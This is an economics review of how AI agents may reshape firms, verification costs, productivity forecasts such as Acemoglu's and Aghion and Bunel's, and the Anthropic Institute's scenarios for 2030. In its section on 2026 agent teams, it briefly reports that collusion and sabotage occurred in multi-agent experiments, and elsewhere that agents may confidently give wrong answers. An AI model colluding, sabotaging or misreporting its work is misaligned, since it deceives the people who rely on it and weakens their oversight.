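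For example, suppose each AI worker takes on one project a month, and a human expert needs two of the month's 20 working days to answer a question. Then *h* is 0.1. If the AI can solve half of the problems, one expert can support 20 AI workers. At 90 percent the number is 100, and at 99 percent it is 1,000. Small improvements in reliability can greatly increase how many AI workers one person can support. A firm can also run AI workers without an expert and abandon the projects they cannot finish. With 90 percent reliability, it would lose only a tenth of its potential output.

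In Ide and Talamàs's model, the effect of AI on firm size depends on how much the AI knows. "Basic" AI has the knowledge of people who were workers before it arrived. The best human experts switch to supporting AI workers, which leaves human workers with less knowledgeable help, and firms become smaller and less productive. "Advanced" AI has the knowledge of people who were solvers, the experts who advised workers. It takes over some of their advisory work and pushes the least knowledgeable solvers into routine production, and firms become larger and more productive. Total output is higher when AI can complete projects than when it can only give advice, but the least knowledgeable people tend to gain more from AI that only advises.

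Ide and Talamàs find that no firm uses AI as both worker and solver, because a copy knows only what the original knows, so a manager who is a copy of the staff cannot answer their questions. This is hard to reconcile with Patel's picture. But they also find that a weaker AI model can coexist with a stronger one if it needs much less computing. Patel's firm could have such a hierarchy, since its central AI might use $100 billion of computing a year while cheaper, specialised copies do routine work.

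Ide and Talamàs assume that there are more worthwhile projects than people and computers to pursue them, so firms compete for computing until its rent equals everything an AI worker can produce alone. An AI worker that completes 90 percent of its projects rents for 90 percent of the value of a completed project. Adding AI workers would be technically easy, but the owners of the computers would collect most of the gain.

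The model's most fragile assumption is that a worker who cannot solve a problem knows it and asks for help. An AI agent may instead confidently give a wrong answer. Hadfield and Koh point out that copies of the same agent can make the same errors, so extra copies may not catch the mistake. If one reviewer misses a tenth of all flaws, adding a second whose misses are independent reduces the share missed to a hundredth, while adding a copy that misses the same flaws leaves it at a tenth.

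### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel expects the central AI of an automated firm to learn from everything its copies see, including every customer conversation and engineering decision, whereas a chief executive today sees mostly summaries. The copies might exchange their internal representations without first turning them into words, and the central AI could pass what one copy learned to all the others.

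This would weaken a famous argument against central planning. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is local, temporary or hard to express, so decisions should rest with the people who have it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reconsider the argument for a world with very capable AI. Their example is a chain of cafés whose managers know their neighbourhoods' tastes.

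If managers cannot pass on that knowledge, then in the model it is better for them to own the cafés. Ownership gives them a stronger reason to learn about their customers, because they keep more of the benefit if they fall out with headquarters. If AI can record and transfer the knowledge, headquarters can have both the knowledge and control of the cafés, which lets it coordinate them.

For two cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more value when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, a λ above 1.6 is enough. Central ownership can also produce more value below that threshold.

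Headquarters must also be able to process the information. If it can follow only *K* of *N* similar cafés, the condition becomes λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, 2.4 if it can follow 50, and 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI that can read reports from every café could therefore make central control worthwhile even when the gains from coordination are modest.

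Retail chains began centralizing decisions decades ago. In the 1980s, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. These cases show that central control can work with much weaker computers than today's, though many other things also changed in retail over those 30 years. Earlier research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that information technology decentralized decisions in some firms.

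Headquarters can pool only what someone has noticed and recorded. A café manager who no longer makes decisions has less reason to learn what the neighbours like, so the supply of new local knowledge may shrink. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to do worse on rare cases with little data, and note that a local decision-maker has an advantage when a response must come within milliseconds. They think such cases will become a smaller part of the economy as AI improves. Their prediction of larger firms and more concentrated industries depends most on this claim.

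### Copying the whole firm

Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that a successful company cannot easily copy itself because it consists of people. A fully automated firm could copy its staff, working methods and knowledge together. Its owners could start 100 versions in different industries, give each $100 million, and expand the ones that succeed.

Patel does not think this must end with one firm running the whole economy. A company learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are any good, and a very large firm may drift away from what customers want because so much of its activity is internal. Shareholders would also have trouble supervising it, because the AI managers would know almost everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

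Competition is another limit. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a founder with many AI employees would probably face rivals with equally cheap AI. Lower costs would then benefit customers more than the founder. Patel expects firms to protect themselves with private data and intellectual property, such as Tesla's millions of hours of recorded driving, but Chatterji and colleagues say AI might work out competitors' secrets. They also note that existing firms must move skilled people from production to redesigning their processes, which gives new firms a chance to enter.

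Economists disagree about whether these changes would make firms larger. Hadfield and Koh see a tendency toward concentration, because agents generate training data as they work and a firm can pass any improvement to every copy of an agent. They cite a model in which a few large firms operating across industries suddenly replace many specialised ones as organisational costs fall.

Klein and Wieczorek predict smaller, specialised firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Their argument starts with the number of connections between the parts of a system. If every part must connect to every other, 10 parts need 45 connections and 100 parts need 4,950, and the next part adds another 100. If every part connects once to a shared technical standard, 100 parts need only 100 connections, and the next part adds one. With such a standard, a company could assemble a service from many outside AI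 agents without a large department to make them work together.

The cost of checking the result may still grow quickly. For a task that involves *k* agents, Klein and Wieczorek write this cost as *b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*². The first term covers checks on each agent's work and grows slowly if the same tests can be reused, which makes γ less than 1. The second term covers consistency between agents, where *q* is the share of agents whose work must agree. If *b* and *d* are 1 and γ is 0.5, going from 4 agents to 16 raises the cost from 2 to 4 when *q* is zero, and from 10 to 132 when *q* is 0.5.

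Klein and Wieczorek accept that their structure suits research or drafting better than bank ledgers and safety-critical controls, where many parts must agree exactly. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems. So far, they have only anecdotal evidence for their predictions.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic as Klein and Wieczorek, but to argue for larger firms. Both papers replace connections between every pair of units with one connection per unit, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect the units through headquarters rather than a public standard. The saving in connections does not determine the size of firms, because an open standard favours small specialists while a private one favours its owner.

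### When people have to check the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) think the main limit will be people's capacity to check what AI has done. Computing and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the work falls more slowly because it depends on human time and experience.

Suppose an AI agent summarises a contract for $1, and a lawyer who costs $100 an hour needs 30 minutes to check it. Each summary then costs $51. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only to $50.10. A firm that wants 1,000 summaries a day needs about 63 lawyers working eight hours each to check them. Twice as many summaries require twice as many lawyers, so the firm still has to hire in order to expand, though it hires people to review summaries instead of writing them.

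Firms could save money by not checking AI's work. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because a firm that uses it unchecked keeps the profit while others bear much of the risk. They also expect fewer people to be able to review AI's work, because people become experts partly by doing routine work early in their careers, and AI takes over that work first. Using AI to check AI may create false confidence if both miss the same errors.

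The argument is weakest where it treats human time as a firm limit on verification. The lawyer could check one summary in ten, which would lower the average cost to $6, though mistakes in the other nine would get through. Better tools can also speed up each check, and for some kinds of work a computer can do nearly all the checking. Several large projects in 2026 show how much difference automated checking makes.

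### What teams of agents did in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, though mathematicians had expected the job to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every logical step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. The human mathematical input came from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told the agents which parts to do first.

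The agents used about six billion output tokens. At the list price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), those tokens would cost $240,000, or about $8 for each intermediate theorem, not counting the text the agents read. The agents used an internal model, so this is only a rough estimate.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The project recovered when Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), its developers' group, explains that the platform keeps one shared tree of mathematical statements and records which depend on which. An agent could choose an unproved statement from the tree and work on it while others worked on different ones. The agents had been easy to copy, but they didn't become a productive team until they had a reliable shared record.

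*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the result with general tools and a shared database. Anthropic says a Fable 5.2 formalisation of the theorem took 30 hours. If both figures describe the same run, at least ten times as many agents finished about nine times faster. The newer model probably accounts for part of that speedup, so the extra agents alone contributed less.

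A larger project took on the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages written by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors, four of them core. The work turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and Axiom consulted experts in the field about the corrections.

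A team led from Tsinghua University had been working toward the same theorem with another system. By August the team had formalised four major results on the way to it, in 994,000 lines of code, according to Han (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster, but the system made changes one at a time when they could affect the whole project. It also stopped and passed doubtful material to people.

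Formal proof is close to an ideal case for a team of agents. Once the team has fixed the statement of a theorem, any proof that Lean accepts will do, and nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. People still need to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, but that takes far less time than reading 13 million lines.

Ordinary software has weaker checks, because a test covers only the cases someone tries. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system's kernel, which is a demanding test, but it could still fail on another program.

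Much of a company's work has no comparable test. A firm may wait a year to find out whether a price change was wise, and even then it cannot be sure what sales would have been otherwise. Agents also have trouble cooperating as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), though they work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs. Collusion and sabotage also occurred in the experiments. The mathematical projects are therefore good evidence that AI teams can grow quickly in proof and well-tested programming, but much weaker evidence about strategy, negotiation or management.

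### Costs that cheaper AI leaves in place

A firm remains responsible for its mistakes, however little its AI workers cost. If one transaction in 10,000 causes a loss of $50,000, the expected cost is $5 per transaction. These losses are also harder to insure against when the workers share a model, because one flaw can affect thousands of customers at once.

The law has not settled who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a person or company that is responsible for its actions, but courts seldom hold people liable for behaviour they could not have foreseen. Another option is to make agents legal persons, as corporations are. The agents would then need assets of their own that a court could seize.

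Licensing rules can require a firm staffed by AI to hire people as it grows. Pilots, physicians and engineers need professional licences, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such rules to reserve some decisions for people. If a physician must approve every prescription, an online clinic needs more physicians as it gains patients. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may instead license the AI system. One approval might then cover every copy, which would turn a cost per patient into a fixed cost.

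Finding customers is also unlikely to become free. Ide and Talamàs don't specify where the firms in their model get projects, but a real company has to win its projects from customers. AI can write huge numbers of sales messages, but competitors can use it to do the same, and customers will have no more time to read them. If rival firms use their savings to bid for the same advertising space, the cost of winning a customer could rise.

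Physical goods still need materials, warehouses and transport. The table uses invented figures to compare an online accounting service with a furniture shop. Each spends $60 per customer a year on support, engineering, administration and management. AI lowers that to $6, including the cost of the extra computing.

| Yearly cost per customer | Accounting service, before | Accounting service, after | Furniture shop, before | Furniture shop, after |
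|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work that AI can do | $60 | $6 | $60 | $6 |
| Existing computing | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Advertising | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Liability and licensed review | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Goods and delivery | $0 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Total | $100 | $46 | $500 | $446 |

The accounting service's costs fall by 54 percent and the shop's by 11 percent. Halving the price of AI again would save each only another $3 per customer. By then advertising would be the accounting service's largest expense, and the shop would still spend $400 on making and delivering the furniture.

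## Adding up cost savings task by task: Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

A fall in one company's costs lowers the whole economy's costs in proportion to how much people spend on what the company sells. In the last example, AI cut the accounting service's costs by 54 percent and the furniture shop's by 11 percent. If such accounting services made up 1 percent of all spending and such furniture shops 2 percent, the two savings together would cut the economy's costs by 0.76 percent (0.54 × 1 + 0.11 × 2). The same labour and capital could then produce about 0.76 percent more, which is a rise in TFP.

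### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that this kind of addition works for a whole economy. Let *s* be a task's share of total spending and *c* the fraction by which its cost falls. Then, with one term for every task:

TFP gain ≈ *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + *s*₃*c*₃ + …

With the theorem, forecasters don't have to predict where the freed workers will go. Suppose AI saves an insurer $1 million of clerks' time. In an efficient economy, employers compete for workers until each wage matches what the worker adds to output, so clerks who earned $1 million at the insurer will add about $1 million of output somewhere else. The result fails if wages and prices don't reflect value well, for example because of monopolies. It also fails if the clerks can't find other jobs, because the insurer then saves money but the economy produces no more.

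The formula becomes less accurate for large changes because spending shares shift as costs fall. The builder needs both designs and bricklaying, with half of all spending on each. If designs become 10 percent more plentiful, the formula gives 5 percent more output, and the exact figure is 4.8 percent. For video and classroom lessons, which can replace each other, the exact figure is 4.9 percent. If designs or video lessons become ten times as plentiful, holding the shares at one-half would raise output from 100 to 316. The exact results are 182 for the builder, whose spending shifts to scarce bricklaying, and 433 for the lessons, where spending shifts to video.

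Most forecasts for the next few years involve changes small enough for the formula to work well. In an example from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does 12 percent of the work people used to do, at 36 percent lower cost. The formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent, while the exact solution is 2.9 percent. An error of that size cannot explain a tenfold disagreement between two teams using the formula.

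### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, replaces the long list of tasks with four averages:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The 0.20 is the share of tasks exposed to AI, weighted by their contribution to GDP. It comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who assessed which tasks a language model could speed up significantly.

The 0.23 is the share of exposed tasks that firms will find profitable to hand to AI within ten years. Acemoglu took the figure from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs are better known than those of other AI. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had found that American firms would save money by using computer vision for only 23 percent of the tasks it could do.

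The 0.27 is the saving in labour costs, averaged from two experiments. Productivity rose 14 percent in the first month for customer service agents with an AI assistant, and 40 percent for analysts using ChatGPT. But a worker who produces 27 percent more per hour costs only 21 percent less per unit of work, so treating these productivity gains as cost savings makes the estimate slightly too high on this point.

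The 0.535 is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks. AI saves workers' time, but the firm still pays for the office and the equipment.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of the economy that AI affects, 4.6 percent. Multiplying the other two gives the fall in costs there, 14 percent. The product of these results is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. The April 2024 draft put labour's share at 0.57, which gives the better-known figure of 0.71 percent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned that this was a ten-year total and said 0.71 points a year would have been plausible.

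Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to recognise. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the context, and there is often no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for these harder tasks lowered the draft's estimate to below 0.55 percent.

### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

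Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula two months after Acemoglu's draft:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool for trying out the formula, compares the two groups of inputs. Because the inputs multiply, the last column of the table uses the logarithm of each ratio to divide the gap among them.

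| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks profitable to hand to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

Different estimates of exposure account for almost half of the gap. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60 percent comes from an IMF study that compared AI's abilities with those each occupation requires, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated individual tasks. The IMF figure is also not weighted by GDP, though Aghion and Bunel think weighting would make little difference as long as exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few industries.

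The more serious problem is that the exposure figure and the cost savings cover different sets of tasks. A broad definition of exposure includes many tasks on which AI helps only a little, but the savings come from experiments on tasks that suit AI well. Multiplying the 60 percent exposure figure by those savings probably overstates the gain. Acemoglu's narrower exposure figure fits the experiments better.

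Aghion and Bunel have the stronger case on profitability. They object that Acemoglu's 23 percent is based on the cost of AI at the time of the study, as if that cost would not fall for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues also calculated that if costs fell 22 percent a year, the rate an earlier study had found for computing, about half of the exposed tasks would become profitable to automate within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent.

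Aghion and Bunel changed Acemoglu's estimate of cost savings in two ways. They put the customer service gain at about 25 percent, the level it settled at after a few months, and they added an experiment in which programmers gained 55.8 percent. Acemoglu had left out that experiment because the task was too narrow. The average gain across these two studies and a third is 40 percent.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year when they use the lowest and highest values they considered reasonable. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of that range.

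Aghion and Bunel also checked their result against two earlier waves of technology. As factories adopted electricity, European productivity growth rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in the 1920s. During the digital wave around 2000, American productivity growth rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year.

Both gains faded within about a decade, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's effect on ordinary production to do the same. The comparison is of little use for predicting timing, because factories took about thirty years to reorganise around electric motors.

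### What has changed since 2024

Both forecasts date from 2024, and AI progress has made their assumptions about computing costs out of date. Acemoglu's figure includes no fall in these costs, and Aghion and Bunel's includes a fall of 22 percent a year, but the price of a given AI ability has been falling by 80 to 90 percent a year.

Even when computing is cheap, automating a task may not be profitable, because firms also pay to fit AI into their operations and check its output. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11 percent of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by pay. The share rises substantially when one system serves the whole economy, and the researchers expect it to be considerably larger for language models.

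Acemoglu's exposure figure now looks too low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues treat 20 percent as the low end of what Eloundou and colleagues' ratings support, and 50 percent as near the high end. Records of Claude use from late 2025 already put exposure at 14 percent of American work, counting assistance at half weight and tasks for which Claude is rarely used at zero, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

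The savings have grown too. Korinek and colleagues use evidence from newer field trials and leading firms to estimate a gain of 35 to 57 percent per task in mid-2026. Their figures are much lower than the fivefold gain implied by an analysis of conversations with Claude, which is close to the saving on the Bun rewrite.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts a productivity gain of 175 percent into Acemoglu's formula as if it were a cost saving, and gets 20 percent more TFP over a decade. But a cost cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and a worker who produces 2.75 times as much costs 64 percent less per unit. For gains this large, the formula works better with the natural logarithm of 2.75, which is about 1, than with 1.75. That change alone lowers the result to about 12 percent.

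Economists still disagree most about adoption. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that it handled only about 10 percent of the work within the tasks it affected. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), Acemoglu still expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years, close to his original estimate of 4.6 percent. His cautionary example is the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor choice of markets and compatibility problems.

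It is also unclear how much of a saving on one task reaches the wider economy. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish records in which adopting chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours. This is limited evidence against a productivity gain, because workers could produce more in the same hours for the same pay.

### The same sum with 2026 inputs

The formula can be used to estimate how much AI had already raised TFP by mid-2026. Multiplying Korinek and colleagues' readings (14 percent of tasks, 10 percent use, a logarithmic gain of 0.30, or 35 percent, and a labour share of 0.60) gives a TFP gain of 0.25 percent. This is too small to see in national statistics, consistent with the small effect Carollo and colleagues found, but it is more than a third of Acemoglu's total for the whole decade.

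For the next ten years, a reasonable set of inputs is:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.57 = 0.051

Exposure of 40 percent is within the range of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and well below the 62 percent of American workers who are in cognitive occupations. The assumption that AI is used for half of the exposed work comes from Aghion and Bunel, and requires use to rise fivefold from 2026. The figure of 0.45, equivalent to a productivity gain of 57 percent, is the top of the mid-2026 range, so it allows for little further improvement in AI. The labour share also comes from Aghion and Bunel.

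The result is about 5 percent over the decade, or 0.5 percentage points a year. Allowing for tasks that are hard to substitute (an elasticity of 0.5) lowers it to 4.6 percent, which is about seven times Acemoglu's estimate and two-thirds of Aghion and Bunel's.

Other inputs can produce very different answers. With 20 percent exposure, 20 percent use and a gain of 0.30, the total is 0.7 percent, the same as in Acemoglu's draft. If the gain per task were fivefold and the other central inputs stayed the same, the approximate formula would give 1.8 points a year. The exact calculation gives 1.3, so the formula is unreliable for gains that large.

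Published estimates that use the same approach fall mostly between these extremes. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up the gains in 65 American industries and estimates as much as 0.9 points a year, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of Claude use.

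### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out new products because it weights each task by what people already spend on it. In 1990 nobody spent anything on web search, so a forecast made that year would have given it a weight of zero. A treatment for a disease that doctors cannot yet treat would also get a weight of zero.

Faster research is missing too, since Aghion and Bunel say they count only AI's effect on producing goods and services. AI that helps people find new ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, a possibility covered by the later model of automated research. Aghion and Bunel also point out a practical limit, which is that AI can suggest millions of new materials but someone still has to test them.

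Some omissions could make the estimates too high. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few companies controlling data and computing power will keep out new competitors. They describe how large digital firms helped raise American productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, then grew dominant enough to discourage innovative newcomers.

Finally, the formula measures TFP, not GDP, so it leaves out the investment that AI encourages. If the capital stock grew in line with output, a 5.1 percent TFP gain would eventually raise GDP by more than 8 percent (5.1 ÷ 0.6). The Anthropic Institute model includes this growth in capital.

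Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from investment instead of tasks. Five large technology companies spent $381 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that this spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and further advances could add far more. The 5-point figure includes the effect of extra capital, so it is not directly comparable with Acemoglu's. It also depends on the companies being right about future profits, and telecommunications companies that invested heavily in the late 1990s misjudged theirs.

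## Three scenarios to 2030: the Anthropic Institute model

Korinek and colleagues model the American economy from 2026 to 2030, including the investment that the cost-saving formula leaves out. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. An AI company may benefit when people expect AI to have large effects, so the assumptions need checking. According to Anthropic's online tool for trying out the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, eighteen outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on an early draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

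### The inputs

The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one particular contract. A scenario sets five inputs:

- The share of tasks affected, *m*, is the fraction of all paid work, weighted by wages, that AI can help with or take over.
- Diffusion, *d*, is the fraction of instances of those tasks for which people actually use AI. If firms use it on 40 of every 100 contracts, *d* is 0.40.
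- The gain per task, *a*, is the natural logarithm of the rise in productivity. A value of 0.45 means 57 percent more work for the same cost.
- The automated share, ψ, is the fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does outright. A worker does the rest with AI's help.
- The new-task ratio, ρ, is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
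|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected, *m* | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Diffusion, *d* | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of all work done with AI, *m* × *d* | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automated share, ψ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task, ρ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Elasticity of substitution across tasks, σ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Elasticity of the supply of capital | 3 | 3 | 3 |

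All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with 14 percent of tasks affected and 10 percent diffusion, so AI is involved in 1.4 percent of all work. The 2030 values are assumptions, though some have a basis in current data. About half of the conversations on Claude's website look like automation, as do about three-quarters of the requests sent through other companies' software. Between 1987 and 2017, new tasks appeared about half as fast as old ones were automated, and the modest scenario assumes the same ratio. The extreme scenario's ratio of zero has no precedent in the American data that Korinek and colleagues cite.

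In the model, AI can be used only for cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. These jobs employ 62 percent of American workers. The elasticity of 0.5 makes every task essential, as in the earlier example of the builder. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1.

The elasticity of the supply of capital measures how much more capital becomes available when its rental price rises. Without AI, a dollar's worth of capital rents for 11.5 cents a year in the model, with 5 cents covering wear and 6.5 cents going to the owner as a return. With an elasticity of 3, each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent.

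### From 3 percent more productivity to 8 percent more output

Hulten's theorem gives the rise in TFP. In the substantial scenario it is labour's share of income multiplied by the first three inputs:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This is about 3 percent, and it would be the same whether AI automated the work or assisted the workers. The rise in GDP does depend on that choice, because automated tasks need capital. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for the rise in output per worker, in which *r* is the rise in the rental price of capital and 0.4/0.6 is the ratio of capital's income to labour's:

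output gain ≈ *mda* + (1 − ρ)ψ*md* − (1 − σ)ψ*mda* − σ × (0.4/0.6) × *r*

| Part of the formula | Substantial scenario | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper work, if capital grows in line with output | 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 | +0.054 |
| Tasks that move from workers to machines | 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.12 | +0.068 |
| Difficulty of substituting between tasks | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.054 | −0.020 |
| More expensive capital | 0.5 × 0.667 × 0.045 | −0.015 |
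| Total | | +0.086 |

The first part is the TFP gain divided by labour's share (0.032 ÷ 0.6), because capital grows along with output.

The second part comes from automation. AI does 12 percent of all work, three-quarters of it alone, so machines take over 9 percent of the work. One new human task appears for every four automated, which reduces workers' net loss to just under 7 percent. The displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, so each gets about 7 percent more labour. Output can rise by about as much if machines increase their work by the same proportion, which takes more capital.

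The third part is negative because the tasks are essential, so spending shifts toward the work that people still do.

The last part is the cost of competing for capital. At unchanged prices, firms would want 17.2 percent more capital, about 5 points to keep up with higher output and 12 points to do the automated tasks. Each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases supply by 3 percent and reduces demand by 0.83 percent. For supply to meet demand, the price must rise by 4.5 percent (17.2 ÷ 3.83), which increases the supply of capital by 13.5 percent.

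The total of 0.086 is in logarithms, and converts to 9.0 percent. The full simulation also accounts for displaced workers who are between jobs and gives 8.3 percent.

Growth accounting gives the same total in fewer steps. TFP contributes 3.2 points and capital contributes 5.4 (0.4 × 13.5), so more than half of the extra output comes from investment. If AI only assisted workers, TFP would rise by the same 3.2 percent, but firms would need much less new capital and output would rise by only about 5 percent.

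### Results for 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
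| Average wage above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the modest scenario, the TFP gain by 2030 reaches what Acemoglu projects over ten years. In the substantial scenario, growth in the final year is faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

The growth rates in the table are changes in logarithms. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is 16.6 percent by the usual year-on-year measure, and an economy that kept growing at that rate would be ten times as rich in 15 years. The scenario shows a very large rise in output within a few years, but the model gives no reason to expect that growth rate to last. AI's share of all work rises from about 17 percent to 30 percent during 2029 alone, and most of that year's growth comes from this shift and the investment that accompanies it. The shift must eventually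 end, because AI can never do more than 62 percent of the work in the model.

Workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario. GDP is 32 percent larger than without AI, but labour's share of it is 45 percent instead of 60 percent, so total labour income is nearly the same. Capital income is 81 percent higher. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because those workers have become relatively scarce.

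Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 17.9 percent in this scenario. That figure depends heavily on how slowly wages adjust. If cognitive wages could fall immediately to the level at which employers would hire everyone available, those wages would drop 42 percent, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

The labour share might already be lower than the model assumes. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) puts it at a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though the level depends on the measure used. Starting from 53 percent would reduce the substantial scenario's TFP gain from 3.2 to 2.9 percent.

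### What separates the scenarios

GDP rises about five times as much in the substantial scenario as in the modest one, and about four times as much in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one. The next table starts from the substantial scenario and replaces some of its inputs with the extreme values, using the model's exact equations. Its figures are for a case in which displaced workers find new jobs at once, to isolate the effect of AI.

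| Inputs raised to their extreme values | GDP above the no-AI path |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Gain per task | 11% |
| Automated share and new tasks | 12% |
| Share of tasks affected and diffusion | 25% |
| All five | 43% |

The amount of work AI does has the largest effect. The output formula multiplies diffusion by the share of tasks affected, and every positive term depends on that product. The five inputs also reinforce one another, because a large gain per task matters more when AI does more tasks. In the full simulation, unemployment and slow moves between occupations reduce the last figure from 43 to 32 percent.

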